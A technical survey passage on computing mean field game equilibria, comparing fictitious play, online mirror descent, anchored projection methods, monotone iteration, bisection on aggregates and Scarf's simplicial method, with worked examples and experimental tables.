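In the left-or-right game where crowding is penalized twice as heavily on the right, two thirds of the players go left in equilibrium. If everyone starts on the left and players go left when indifferent, the average share on the left is 1, 0.5, 0.667, 0.75, 0.6, 0.667, 0.714, 0.625 and so on. After k rounds, this average is within 1/(3k) of the equilibrium share. Only the average is worth reporting, because the latest best response always sends everyone to one side, where a player could gain 1 or 2 by deviating.

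Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, prove a rate for the continuous-time version. If time t replaces the number of rounds, the average flow ρ moves toward the best response b at speed (b − ρ)/t. Its exploitability is φ = ⟨r(ρ), b − ρ⟩, which changes for two reasons. The movement toward b reduces φ at the rate φ/t. Rewards also change along the way, which adds t⟨dr/dt, dρ/dt⟩, and the Lasry–Lions condition makes this term zero or negative. (The best response changes too, but because it is optimal, this has no first-order effect.) Therefore

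dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t,

and exploitability falls at least as fast as 1/t. An appendix to *Scaling up Mean Field Games with Online Mirror Descent* (2021) gives the same argument for several interacting populations.

A computer runs the procedure in discrete rounds, and Perrin and colleagues only conjecture a convergence rate of 1/√k for this version. Hadikhanloo and Silva's *Finite mean field games* (2018) proves that the discrete procedure converges in finite games with monotone, Lipschitz costs, but gives no rate.

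Perrin and her coauthors tested the discrete algorithm on two games with 100 positions each. In the first, which lasts 30 periods, players want to stay close to the population's average position. In the second, people on a circular beach want to be near a bar but dislike crowds, so the reward subtracts the logarithm of the local population share. With exact computation, exploitability fell at a rate close to 1/k in both games. Only the beach game satisfies the theorem's assumptions. The first game does not, because a player's movement depends on the average position m and because the reward for being close to it adds a positive multiple of (m − m′)² to the Lasry–Lions sum. Fictitious play can therefore work in games the theorem does not cover.

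Averaging with shrinking weights also converges in the stationary capacity model, where plain iteration got stuck in a two-cycle. In that model, F is continuous and decreasing in a single aggregate. Each step of the averaged iteration either moves closer to the equilibrium or overshoots it by an amount that shrinks with the weight, so the errors vanish. The modeler does not need to know how steep F is, but progress is slow in the late rounds because the weights are small.

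### Potential games and the Frank–Wolfe method

In a potential game, each reward r_t(x, a, ρ_t) is the partial derivative of a single function U of the population's flow with respect to ρ_t(x, a). Under local congestion, U is the sum of the terms r⁰ρ − cρ²/2. If U is concave, maximizing it over the feasible flows gives an equilibrium.

Each iteration of Frank and Wolfe's 1956 method for maximizing such a function replaces U with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the feasible point that maximizes this approximation, and moves part of the way there. In a potential game, the slopes of the linear approximation are the rewards against the current average flow, so the point that maximizes it is a player's best response. With a step of 1/k, the method is fictitious play. The largest feasible increase in the linear approximation, which is the method's usual stopping criterion,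 is the exploitability.

This connection gives a rate for the discrete algorithm. Suppose U is concave with curvature at most C, and let h_k be the shortfall from its maximum after k rounds. One step with weight w leaves a shortfall of at most (1 − w)h_k + w²C/2. Applying this bound repeatedly with w = 1/(k + 1) gives a shortfall of at most order log(k)/k. Exploitability is at most √(2Ch_k) once h_k is small, so it falls at least as fast as √(log(k)/k), which is close to the conjectured rate.

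A game can have a potential without being monotone. The herding game has a convex potential, so fictitious play ends at one of several equilibria, depending on where it starts. Conversely, a population that plays rock-paper-scissors against itself satisfies the weak Lasry–Lions condition but has no potential, because more rock raises the payoff of paper while more paper lowers the payoff of rock, and a potential requires these two effects to be equal.

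### From policy iteration to mirror descent

Each round of policy iteration evaluates the current policy against the population it generates, instead of computing a best response. This gives the value Q(x, a) of taking action a in state x and following the current policy afterwards. The new policy takes the action with the highest Q in every state, and the population changes accordingly. In an ordinary decision problem, every round improves the policy. In a mean field game, each round also changes the rewards, and Guo and Laurière point out that the usual proof no longer applies. In a one-period game, Q is the reward, so policy iteration is the same as repeated best responses and alternates forever in the left-or-right game. Convergence results require additional structure, such as monotonicity combined with smoothing.

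Online mirror descent adds a memory. It keeps a running total of the action values from all rounds and applies the softmax rule to the total. With step size η, this amounts to

new σ_t(a | x) ∝ σ_t(a | x) exp(η Q_t(x, a)).

Each round needs one forward pass for the population and one backward pass to evaluate the policy. The formula resembles Cui and Koeppl's logit rule with a prior updated every round, where 1/η takes the place of the temperature. As with their updated prior, the bonus for randomizing does not bias the result.

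In the left-or-right game with η = 1 and an even initial split, the share on the left goes from 0.500 to 0.622, 0.653 and 0.662. Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the error in the log-odds by 1 − 2η/3, which is one third here. The last iterate converges, so no averaging is necessary. But if η exceeds 3, the factor is below −1 and the iteration oscillates.

Perolat, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Mean Field Games by Online Mirror Descent*, prove convergence for the continuous-time version. They measure the distance D from an equilibrium policy σ* to the current policy by relative entropy, weighted by how often players visit each state in equilibrium. If ρ* and ρ are the flows of the two policies, then

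dD/dt = ⟨r(ρ*), ρ − ρ*⟩ + ⟨r(ρ) − r(ρ*), ρ − ρ*⟩.

The first term is at most zero because σ* is optimal against its own population, and the second because of the Lasry–Lions condition. If the condition is strict, D keeps falling until the population is in equilibrium. The theorem does not cover the discrete algorithm or give a convergence rate, and the authors doubt that a general rate exists.

Without strictness, the policy may not converge. In the rock-paper-scissors population, both terms are zero, so the continuous-time policy circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. With discrete steps of any fixed size, the distance grows.

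Perolat and his coauthors also ran the discrete algorithm on very large games:

- On randomly generated games with 2,000 to 20,000 states, it converged faster than fictitious play if the step size was right. A step of 0.1 worked consistently, while a step of 1 was sometimes unstable.
- In the evacuation of a 20-storey building, each floor has 200 × 200 positions and the game lasts 10,000 periods, which makes 8 × 10⁹ combinations of position and date. Mirror descent again converged faster than fictitious play. It needed 0.21 terabytes of memory instead of 0.42, because it does not have to store both an average and a latest best response.
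- In the largest game, a crowd on a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 positions follows a point of interest that moves five times, each time in one of four random directions. Players have to condition on these common shocks, so the number of possible histories multiplies. Counting dates and histories, the game has 2.73 × 10¹¹ states. Fictitious play would have needed 10 terabytes, and the authors compared the two methods only on smaller versions.

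These experiments show that the computation per round is manageable even in huge games, but much of their size comes from the number of dates and histories. At any one date after a given history, the population distribution has a million entries.

### A comparison on crowd motion

Guo and Laurière ran seven methods for 1,000 rounds each on two crowd games with log-density congestion. In the first, people enter a 15 × 15 concert room from twenty cells and have 20 moves to approach two attractions at the bottom wall. In the second, everyone starts in the same corner of a 7 × 7 maze and has 10 moves to reach a target. In half of the runs, each move had a 0.5 probability of being followed by a random extra displacement. The table gives the final exploitability of the best methods.

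| Game | Congestion coefficient | Random displacement | Final exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concert room | 1 | No | 0.0077 (mirror descent, step 0.1) |
| Concert room | 1 | Yes | 0.00075 (mirror descent, step 0.1) |
| Concert room | 10 | No | 0.53 (softmax fictitious play); 0.66 (mirror descent, step 0.01) |
| Concert room | 10 | Yes | 0.17 (fictitious play); 0.46 (softmax fictitious play); 0.48 (mirror descent, step 0.01) |
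| Maze | 1 | No | 0.045 (mirror descent, step 0.1) |
| Maze | 1 | Yes | 0.000095 (mirror descent, step 0.1) |

Mirror descent with a step of 0.1 clearly did best under weak congestion. Under strong congestion, that step left exploitability high and a step of 0.01 did much better, probably because the step multiplies the rewards. When the congestion coefficient is ten times as large, a step of 0.01 gives congestion the same weight as a step of 0.1 did before. Fictitious play was less affected when the rewards changed, probably because it has no step size to tune.

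In the concert room, plain iteration and its softmax version at a temperature of 0.1 both oscillated at high exploitability. Damping with a weight of 0.01 was slow to start. After 100 rounds, the initial guess still made up 37 percent of the average, compared with about 1 percent in fictitious play. Without random displacement, the damped iteration eventually oscillated too.

The softmax version of policy iteration also stayed far from equilibrium, but its temperature of 10 may have been too high. Guo and Laurière tried two step sizes for mirror descent and one setting for each of the other methods, so the ranking reflects these settings more than how the methods perform when well tuned.

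### Monotone inclusion

Rock-paper-scissors shows the need for a method whose last iterate converges in discrete rounds under weak monotonicity, without strict monotonicity or regularization. In August 2026, Aydın, Başar and Saldi provided such a method in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*. They assume that transitions do not depend on the population and that rewards are Lipschitz in the population, with constant L_r.

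Their method works directly with flows. Because transitions are fixed, the feasible flows satisfy linear equations and form a polytope, a bounded convex set with flat faces. A flow ρ* is an equilibrium if no feasible flow gives a higher reward when the population follows ρ*, that is, if ⟨r(ρ*), ρ − ρ*⟩ ≤ 0 for every feasible ρ. The obvious algorithm moves the flow a small step in the direction of higher rewards and then projects it back onto the polytope. In rock-paper-scissors, this direction is always perpendicular to the line from the current flow to the equilibrium, so each small step moves the flow slightly farther from the equilibrium.

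An anchor corrects this drift. Each round also pulls the flow back toward the starting flow ρ⁰:

ρ^{k+1} = projection of (1 − β_k)ρ^k + β_kρ⁰ + α_k r(ρ^k).

The anchor's pull β_k = γ/(k + γ), with a constant γ ≥ 2, shrinks like 1/k, while the step α_k shrinks only like 1/√k. The anchor therefore stabilizes the early rounds, and its pull vanishes in the limit. The projection is a convex quadratic program, solvable in polynomial time.

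The last iterate converges to an exact equilibrium. If there are several, their flows form a convex set, and the method finds the one closest to ρ⁰. After T rounds, a residual that is zero only in equilibrium is at most

25γ √(2H) |S||A| L_r / √(T − 1 + γ),

where H is the number of dates. Exploitability is at most √(2H) times this residual, so it falls at the same rate.

The constants in the bound are very large. With 40 states, three actions, 20 dates, L_r = 1 and γ = 2, the bound on exploitability is about 240,000/√T, which falls below 1 only after about 58 billion rounds. Actual convergence may be much faster, but the paper's main text has no numerical experiments. The paper shows that the 1/√T rate is tight for its algorithm, using essentially the left-or-right game. Fictitious play reaches an error of order 1/k in that game, so the method with the stronger guarantee is not always faster.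 The Lipschitz assumption also excludes the logarithmic crowding penalty used in the crowd experiments, because the logarithm's slope is unbounded near zero.

### Climbing to an extreme equilibrium

With strategic complementarities, plain iteration works, and several equilibria are common. Adlakha and Johari (2010), in *Mean Field Equilibrium in Dynamic Games with Complementarities*, study stationary games whose states lie on a line. One population is higher than another if, for every threshold, a larger share of it lies above the threshold. Their central condition is increasing differences. If state y is higher than state x and population s′ is higher than s, then

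r(y, a, s′) − r(x, a, s′) ≥ r(y, a, s) − r(x, a, s).

The gain from being in a higher state must not fall when the population shifts toward higher states. A higher state, action or population must not make low states more likely in the next period. The return to a higher action must not fall as the player's own state or the population rises.

Under such conditions, a higher conjecture leads to a higher policy, which leads to a higher long-run population, so the equilibrium map is increasing. If the iteration starts with everyone in the lowest state, the first response cannot be lower than the starting point. Because the map is increasing, no later population is lower than the one before it, and the populations rise toward a limit. Every equilibrium is at least as high as the starting point, and applying the map preserves that order, so the populations never exceed any equilibrium. The limit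 is therefore the smallest equilibrium. By the same argument, an iteration that starts with everyone in the highest state falls toward the largest equilibrium.

The herding version of the logit game with c = 3λ illustrates this. From a share of zero, the iteration rises through 4.7, 6.2, 6.7 and 6.9 percent and converges to 7.1 percent. From 100 percent, it falls to 92.9 percent. Every equilibrium lies between these two limits, including the even split, which neither run reaches. If both runs had converged to the same value, the equilibrium would have been unique.

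This method needs no contraction, and jumps in the best response do little harm. A program that iterates upward should choose the lowest of several tied best actions, and one that iterates downward should choose the highest. But the argument gives no general convergence rate, and convergence can be slow where the response curve's slope is close to one.

Adlakha and Johari also prove convergence for a simpler process. Players observe the current distribution, assume it will last forever, follow the best policy for one period, and then observe the new distribution. Starting from the lowest or highest state, the process converges to the smallest or largest equilibrium, respectively, among those whose policies rise with the state. It avoids computing an invariant distribution in every round and is a more plausible description of how people might learn.

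The approach extends to finite horizons. *Submodular Mean Field Games* (2019) proves convergence from suitable starting paths in continuous time, and *A unifying framework for submodular mean field games* (2022) includes discrete-time, finite-state games in which the population affects only costs. Submodular costs correspond to rewards with complementarities. For static games, *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (2026) studies similar one-directional processes from arbitrary starting points and identifies the smallest and largest equilibria that players can reach from each.

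### Which economic models qualify

Models of crowd avoidance satisfy the Lasry–Lions condition if crowding lowers rewards but doesn't affect movement. Quantity competition also satisfies it, at least weakly, if the price falls as total output rises and rivals don't affect the success of a firm's investment. Neither has complementarities. In the capacity model, for example, one more unit of capacity earns α − m, which falls as rivals grow.

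Adlakha and Johari list several models with complementarities. Computer users gain more from protecting their machines when others protect theirs, traders gain more experience from searching when others search harder, and a firm sells more when the makers of complementary goods expand. Some models satisfy the conditions only after a change of variables, which is often possible when rewards separate into a state-dependent part and an action-dependent part.

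Games in which players want to be close to the average position also belong to this group, and they violate the Lasry–Lions condition. They can satisfy a different condition, displacement monotonicity, which concerns how players' marginal costs change as they move. *Particle System Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Large Games* (Tangpi and Touzi, 2026) proves that a noisy gradient method converges in static games under either condition, without assuming that interactions are weak.

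Many other models satisfy neither the Lasry–Lions condition nor complementarity. In the epidemic, transitions depend on the infected share, and the equilibrium map first rises and then drops to zero. Transitions also depend on the population in traffic models where congestion makes the journey longer, not just more costly.

Monotonicity can fail in models of household saving. More capital lowers the interest rate and raises wages, which hurts rich households and helps poor ones. If one population has slightly more capital than another but is much more unequal, the Lasry–Lions sum can be positive, because poor households value an extra dollar more. Complementarity is not guaranteed either, since a lower interest rate makes saving less attractive while higher wages leave households with more to save.

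## Searching over a few aggregates: bisection and simplicial grids

The epidemic and household saving models satisfy neither kind of monotonicity, but in both, the population affects a player only through one number. This number is the infected share in the epidemic model and total capital, which sets wages and interest rates, in a standard saving model. An algorithm can then search for an equilibrium over values of that number instead of over distributions. In the capacity model, a distribution over 40 capacity levels has 39 free values, whereas average production is a single value between 0 and 39.

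Light uses this property to compute equilibria without contraction or monotonicity. He searches for a point where the residual m − F(m) is zero instead of iterating F. He uses bisection when there is one aggregate, and searches a grid of triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts when there are several.

Many models have a single aggregate. In a standard model of quality competition, a firm with quality x earns a profit proportional to (x + 1)^θ / m, where m is the population average of (x + 1)^θ. Drivers on a ridesharing platform care about the share of drivers who are free, because it determines their chance of receiving a request. In Light's inventory model, retailers care about average unmet demand, since customers who find one shop empty try another. This aggregate depends on retailers' orders as well as their stocks, so the last step of the equilibrium map uses the joint distribution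 of states and actions.

### Bisection on the residual

Light's first algorithm starts with an interval [a, b] that contains every value the aggregate can take, a small temperature λ and a tolerance δ. It repeats five steps:

1. Set m to the midpoint, (a + b)/2.
2. Solve the regularized Bellman equation with m held fixed, which gives the logit policy.
3. Compute the invariant distribution s of that policy.
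4. Compute F(m) = M(s) and the residual f(m) = m − F(m).
5. Stop if the residual is at most δ in absolute value. If it is positive, replace b with m, and if it is negative, replace a with m.

A positive residual means the conjecture is higher than the aggregate it generates, so the algorithm continues in the lower half. In the capacity model with a demand intercept of 50, the first midpoint of [0, 39] is 19.5. If firms expect average production of 19.5, they build less than that, so the algorithm discards the upper half. The next conjecture, 9.75, is also too high. The next three, 4.88, 7.31 and 8.53, are too low, and 9.14 is too high. After six evaluations the interval is [8.53, 9.14], which contains the equilibrium at 8.727.

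The proof of convergence uses only continuity and the signs of the residual f at the two ends. The residual is at most zero at a and at least zero at b, as in the one-dimensional existence argument. Every update preserves these signs, because the algorithm replaces the lower end only with points where f is negative and the upper end only with points where f is positive. The interval halves each time, so both ends converge to the same point m*. By continuity, f(m*) is both at most zero and at least zero, so it is zero. The logit policy at m* and its invariant distribution therefore form an equilibrium of the regularized game.

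Light proves that F is continuous if rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously with m. The logit policy then also varies continuously with m, as explained earlier, and so does the transition matrix.

The invariant distribution also varies continuously with the conjecture when it is unique. Let m_k be a sequence of conjectures that converges to m, with invariant distributions s_k. Since there are finitely many states, some subsequence of the s_k converges to a distribution s̄. Taking limits in the equation that makes each s_k invariant shows that s̄ is invariant at m. If m has only one invariant distribution, s̄ must be that one. Every convergent subsequence therefore has the same limit, so the whole sequence converges to it.

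### Steep slopes and several equilibria

The slope of F appears nowhere in this proof. Fixed-point iteration uses F(m) as its next guess, so a steep F throws the guess far away. Bisection uses only the sign of m − F(m), and the next guess is always the midpoint of an interval that contains an equilibrium. After T halvings, the midpoint of the remaining interval is within

(b − a) / 2^(T+1)

of an equilibrium, whatever the shape of F. For the interval [0, 39] and 20 halvings, this bound is 39/2^21, or about 0.00002. Ten more halvings reduce it by another factor of about a thousand.

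The proof does not require a unique equilibrium either, but when there are several, the choice of interval can determine which one the algorithm finds. The logit herding game with c = 3λ has equilibria at shares of about 7, 50 and 93 percent. The intervals [0, 1], [0, 0.95] and [0.04, 1] all meet the sign condition at their endpoints. Bisection on [0, 1] tests 50 percent first and stops there, while on [0, 0.95] it converges to the equilibrium near 7 percent and on [0.04, 1] to the one near 93 percent.

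Bisection lands on the even split only because the interval is symmetric around it. The algorithm closes in only on points where the residual changes from negative to positive. At an equilibrium where F has a slope above one, the residual changes from positive to negative, so bisection misses it unless a midpoint falls exactly on it.

### What the assumptions require

Each conjecture m must lead to exactly one invariant distribution. This holds in a finite model if players can eventually get from any state to any other under the logit policy. The capacity model meets this condition because every firm invests at least 0.05, so it can always grow, and depreciation can always shrink it. Uniqueness fails in a model where people choose one of two technical standards and never switch, because the long-run shares depend on where the population started. F(m) then has no definite value. Adding a small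 probability of switching restores uniqueness, but the long-run shares may then be very sensitive to the conjecture.

Continuity usually fails because of ties between actions, which is why Light adds the entropy bonus. With one aggregate, however, bisection can handle the jumps that ties cause. In the epidemic without regularization, the residual is negative just below the threshold of 0.274 and positive just above it, so the interval shrinks around the equilibrium infected share. This doesn't give the equilibrium policy, because at every midpoint the program has either all susceptible players socialize or none. A second bisection, over the probability of socializing, finds the mixture that keeps the infected share at 0.274.

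The same procedure works in any model where every policy has a unique invariant distribution and rewards and transitions are continuous in m. The policies on either side of the jump are both optimal at the jump, and the aggregate changes continuously as one gradually replaces the other. Adding a small entropy bonus makes the second search unnecessary and reduces players' rewards very little.

Jumps in the rewards or transitions are more serious. In the inventory model, a retailer's demand is its own baseline demand plus a share of other retailers' unmet demand. This sum is usually not a whole number, but the model counts stock in whole units. If the model always rounded to the nearest unit, a tiny change in average unmet demand could shift every retailer's demand by one unit. Mixing actions cannot fill such a gap, so bisection could close in on a point that is not an equilibrium. Light therefore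 rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that preserve the average, which makes the transitions continuous.

The sign conditions hold automatically if a and b are the smallest and largest values the aggregate can take. An average of capacities from 0 to 39 always lies in [0, 39], and a share always lies in [0, 1]. A wide interval adds little computation, since doubling its length requires only one more halving. If the interval is too narrow, bisection can converge to a point that is not an equilibrium. In the capacity model, for example, the residual is negative everywhere on [0, 5], and bisection would converge to 5. A program that uses a guessed interval should first evaluate the residual at both ends.

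The algorithm also needs a finite list of states, whereas capacity, wealth and quality often have no natural upper limit. Light's existence theorem allows unbounded states, but a computer has to cut the range off somewhere. His analysis of the capacity model helps in choosing the cutoff. Even if all firms invest the maximum, the share of firms falls by a factor of at least 0.51/0.49 from one capacity level to the next. So at most about 20 percent of firms have a capacity of 40 or above, 4 percent 80 or above, and 0.8 percent 120 or above. Average capacity also cannot exceed 0.49/0.02 = 24.5, so [0, 24.5] is a safe interval for the average even without an upper limit on capacity.

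### Results for the capacity model

Light timed bisection on the capacity model with a demand intercept of 50, the case where fixed-point iteration ends in a cycle. He also ran Brent's method, which keeps an interval with a sign change but uses the sizes of earlier residuals to estimate where the zero lies.

| Method | Capacity levels | Evaluations of F | Equilibrium average | Final residual | Seconds |
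|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 40 | 30 | 8.7273 | 0.0000039 | 3.12 |
| Brent | 40 | 23 | 8.7273 | 0.0000000002 | 2.42 |
| Bisection | 80 | 32 | 11.4022 | 0.0000041 | 6.23 |
| Bisection | 120 | 22 | 12.3245 | 0.0000014 | 6.65 |

The evaluations include the two at the ends of the interval. Brent's method used fewer evaluations and left a far smaller residual, so it is the better choice when F is smooth and computed accurately. Plain bisection has an advantage when F is noisy, because an error matters only if it changes the sign of the residual.

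The two runs with 40 levels also show how steep F is at the equilibrium. They ended at 8.727307934 and 8.727307917, which differ by 1.7 × 10⁻⁸. The residual is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ at the first point and practically zero at the second. It therefore changes roughly 230 times as fast as m, so the slope of F is about −230, much steeper than the average of −9.44 between 8.70 and 8.75. Damped iteration would need a weight below about 0.009 to converge to the equilibrium. To reach a given residual, bisection needs about eight more halvings than it would if the residual changed only as fast as m, since 2^8 is 256.

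The time per evaluation rises roughly in line with the number of states, from 0.10 seconds with 40 levels to 0.19 with 80 and 0.30 with 120. The number of evaluations does not rise with the number of states, because the search is over m, not the distribution. This makes it practical to compute many equilibria. In the inventory model, Light computed equilibria for 65 combinations of fees, typically with 10 to 15 midpoints each.

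The rows for 80 and 120 levels solve different models, in which firms can grow larger, rather than solving the first model more accurately. Raising the top capacity from 39 to 79 increases equilibrium average production by 31 percent, and raising it to 119 adds another 8 percent. The share of firms at the top level falls from 0.32 percent to 0.04 percent and then to 0.007 percent, so the limit constrains fewer firms each time. If the limit is only a computational convenience, the cutoff at 39 causes an error of at least several units of capacity, while the error from bisection is in the eighth decimal place. It is worth repeating the computation with a larger range before computing more digits.

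### Why the sign test fails with several aggregates

With two aggregates, the residual is a pair of numbers, and their signs at one point do not show where the equilibrium is. Suppose that both aggregates, x and y, lie between 0 and 1, and that players' responses generate

F₁ = 1.4 − 2y (cut off at 0 and 1) and F₂ = 0.4.

At the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), the responses are (0.4, 0.4), so both conjectures exceed the responses by 0.1. A coordinate-by-coordinate bisection would discard all values of x above 0.5, including the only equilibrium, (0.6, 0.4). Lowering y to its equilibrium value raises the response in x by more than the original 0.1 gap.

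Nested bisection is a partial remedy. For each value of y, an inner search finds the x that is consistent with it, and an outer search adjusts y. This works here because each y has exactly one consistent x, which varies continuously with y. If some y has several consistent values of x, the inner search may switch between them as y changes, and the outer search may converge to the y where the switch occurs instead of to an equilibrium.

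Some applied work combines a one-dimensional search with a general-purpose one. In *Mean Field Equilibria for Resource Competition in Spatial Settings* (2017), Yang, Iyer and Frazier describe players' behavior by a short list of thresholds. For each candidate list, a binary search finds one further number. The Nelder–Mead method searches for the thresholds, trying to minimize the distance from equilibrium by comparing its value at a few nearby points. The method is easy to use, but it can stop at a local minimum where the distance is not zero.

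### The simplicial method

A method guaranteed to work in several dimensions has existed since *The Approximation of Fixed Points of a Continuous Mapping* (Scarf, 1966), which showed how to approximate a fixed point that Brouwer's theorem only proves to exist. According to *Simplicial Fixed Point Algorithms* (van der Laan, 1980), this was the first such method, and it came more than fifty years after Brouwer's proof. Scarf wanted to compute prices at which supply equals demand in every market of an economy. In *Herbert Scarf (1930-2015)*, his former students Shoven and Whalley recall using the method to evaluate taxes in the United States and Britain. Their early studies led the US Treasury to develop its own model of this kind.

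A simplex is a line segment in one dimension, a triangle in two and a tetrahedron in three. In n dimensions it has n + 1 corners, or vertices. A triangulation divides a region into simplices that overlap only in common faces. The method applies this idea to the box of possible aggregates in four steps:

1. Divide each axis into q equal intervals, and divide each of the resulting small cubes into simplices. In two dimensions, a diagonal cuts each square into two triangles. In n dimensions, the standard division has n! simplices per cube, one for each order in which one can move along the axes from the lowest corner to the highest.
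2. Compute F at the vertices, and interpolate linearly inside each simplex. A point that is a weighted average of the vertices receives the same weighted average of their F values.
3. Find a simplex that contains a fixed point of the interpolated map. This means finding weights θ that are nonnegative, sum to one and make the weighted average of the vertices' residuals zero. In geometric terms, zero must lie in the convex hull of these residuals.
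4. Make the grid finer and repeat.

At least one simplex must pass the test in step 3. The interpolated map is continuous, and its values stay inside the box because they are averages of points in the box. Brouwer's theorem therefore gives it a fixed point, which lies in some simplex.

In the two-aggregate example, two intervals per axis give 9 vertices and 8 triangles. The triangle with vertices (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0.5) passes the test:

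| Vertex | Response F | Residual | Weight θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | (1, 0.4) | (−0.5, −0.4) | 0.20 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.76 |
| (1, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.6, 0.1) | 0.04 |

The weighted residuals sum to zero in both coordinates. Applying the same weights to the vertices gives (0.52, 0.40), a rough estimate of the equilibrium at (0.60, 0.40). With four intervals per axis, the cutoffs in F no longer affect the relevant triangle, and the estimate is exact.

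In general the estimate improves because F varies little within a small simplex. If a simplex passes the test, the weighted average of its vertices' residuals is zero, so each vertex's residual equals the weighted average of its differences from the others. It is therefore no larger than the most that the residual varies within the simplex. If F has Lipschitz constant K and the simplex has diameter h, the residual at each vertex is at most (1 + K)h. Light proves that, for any ε, a fine enough grid gives an aggregate, a policy and a population all within ε of some regularized equilibrium. His theorem does not give a formula for how fine the grid must be.

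Steepness adds more computation here than in bisection. A response curve as steep as the one in the capacity model adds about eight halvings in one dimension. On a uniform grid in two dimensions, a slope 230 times as steep could require edges about 230 times as short, and therefore about 53,000 times as many vertices. Raising the temperature somewhat makes F less steep and can considerably reduce the number of vertices needed.

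### The cost of each additional aggregate

With q intervals per axis, a grid in n dimensions has (q + 1)^n vertices and n! × q^n simplices. The table shows both counts for 40 intervals per axis and the time needed to evaluate F at every vertex, at 0.1 seconds per evaluation as in the capacity model.

| Aggregates | Vertices | Simplices | Time for all vertices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 40 | 4 seconds |
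| 2 | 1,681 | 3,200 | 3 minutes |
| 3 | 68,921 | 384,000 | 2 hours |
| 4 | 2,825,761 | 61,440,000 | 3 days |
| 5 | 115,856,201 | 12,288,000,000 | 4 months |

Dividing each axis into forty intervals gives an accuracy of only about 2.5 percent of its range. In one dimension, bisection reaches that accuracy with five or six evaluations.

A program does not have to evaluate F at every vertex. Light's version starts by assigning the same guess to all of them, so the first simplex to pass the test is one that contains the guess. The program computes F at the n + 1 vertices of that simplex, looks for a simplex that passes the test with the new values, and repeats. If it can compute F exactly, each round either evaluates at least one new vertex or selects a simplex whose vertices have all been evaluated, which ends the search. Finding the next simplex may still require checking a large part of the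 grid, but each check is only a small linear problem. Starting from the solution on a coarser grid also helps. For a saving model with two groups of households, Light first used 40 intervals per axis, then used the result as the initial guess for a grid with 400.

Scarf avoided searching the whole grid by following a path. The program moves from one cell to a neighboring one by replacing a single vertex, and evaluates the map once per move. As in the End-of-the-Line puzzle, the path never branches and must end, and it can end only at an approximate fixed point. Scarf originally used cells called primitive sets, which needed a lot of memory, and triangulations soon replaced them.

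According to van der Laan, the early methods also had to start outside the region of interest and used a fixed grid, so a coarse solution could not help find a finer one. In the 1970s, Merrill developed a method that can start anywhere, and Eaves developed one that refines the grid as it runs. Van der Laan and Talman later designed restart methods that avoid the extra dimension both earlier methods needed.

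Path-following often visits only a small part of the grid, and Scarf conjectured that the typical number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of variables. But *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points* proves that in the worst case, the number of steps can grow exponentially with the number of digits of accuracy. This bound applies to every general-purpose method that uses only evaluations of the map. Bisection, by contrast, takes three or four more evaluations for each extra digit.

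Chen and Deng's *Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point* shows that, for any fixed number n ≥ 2 of aggregates, the worst case takes on the order of q^(n−1) evaluations, so the best method saves roughly one dimension compared with a full grid. *Fixed Point Computation* (2025) presents the first general method that is faster than exhaustive search, assuming that small random disturbances smooth out the worst cases. It also proves that the number of evaluations must still grow exponentially with the dimension.

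A contraction needs far fewer evaluations. *Computing a Fixed Point of Contraction Maps in Polynomial Queries* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2024) gives an algorithm that finds a point the map moves by at most ε in on the order of n log(1/ε) evaluations, when distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. The simplicial method is therefore most useful for models with two or three aggregates and no contraction. It is impractical for the crowd games of the previous section, because players respond to the density in their own cell and a 15 × 15 room has 225 such densities.

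### How new is the guarantee?

Light writes that, to the best of his knowledge, these are the first algorithms with global convergence guarantees for this class of models. Earlier guarantees for mean field equilibria mostly depend on contraction, Lasry–Lions monotonicity or complementarity, and his theorems need none of these. Bisection itself, however, is one of the oldest algorithms in numerical mathematics, and economists have long bracketed the interest rate in models of household saving.

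For the best-known of these models, the conditions that guarantee bisection will work were available in 1994. *Notes on Aiyagari (1994)* reproduces the relevant pages of Aiyagari's article. For a given wage, average savings vary continuously with the interest rate, but do not necessarily rise with it. They grow without limit as the interest rate approaches the rate at which households discount the future, and at low enough rates households borrow as much as they can. Firms' demand for capital stays finite and positive over this range. If wages also adjust continuously, the gap between savings and the demand for capital changes sign, so bisection must find an equilibrium. The standard method also resembles Light's algorithm. In QuantEcon's online lecture *The Aiyagari Model*, readers pick a value for total capital, compute prices and the households' best savings policy, and check whether average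 savings match the initial value.

But the recipe does not specify how to choose the next value, so a general theorem is useful. The lecture notes on Aiyagari recommend a damped update with a fixed weight, although the model they describe would support bisection. Light's theorem provides a short list of conditions that modelers can check in any finite model with one aggregate, and the entropy bonus resolves ties between actions.

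For several aggregates, the guarantee for a known model follows almost directly from Scarf's work if F is continuous. Light's main addition there is a proof that the search still converges when the program must estimate F at each vertex from simulated play.

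## Methods used in industry models and in heterogeneous-agent macroeconomics

Economists computed equilibria of this kind long before general convergence theorems covered their models. Their methods usually combine a search over one number with damping, Newton's method or a linear approximation. These programs are fast, but often no theorem guarantees that they converge.

### Entry and investment in an industry

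In an oblivious equilibrium, where firms respond to the industry's long-run average, the unknowns are the entry rate and the firms' strategy, which specifies investment and exit at every quality level. Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy (2010), in *Computational Methods for Oblivious Equilibrium*, find them with two nested loops. The outer loop picks an entry rate by bisection, and the inner loop looks for a strategy that is optimal at that entry rate:

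1. Compute the expected number of firms at each quality level under the current strategy μ.
2. Solve a single firm's dynamic program against this average industry, which gives a best response μ*.
3. Replace μ with μ + (μ* − μ)/n^(2/3), where n counts the rounds so far.
4. Stop when μ and μ* nearly coincide.

The program then compares the discounted value of entering with the entry cost. The outer loop raises the entry rate if the value exceeds the cost and lowers it otherwise.

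The damping weight is 1 in the first round, 0.25 in the eighth and 0.01 in the thousandth. It shrinks more slowly than the 1/k weight in fictitious play, so later rounds still move the strategy noticeably. The exponent 2/3 was chosen by experiment.

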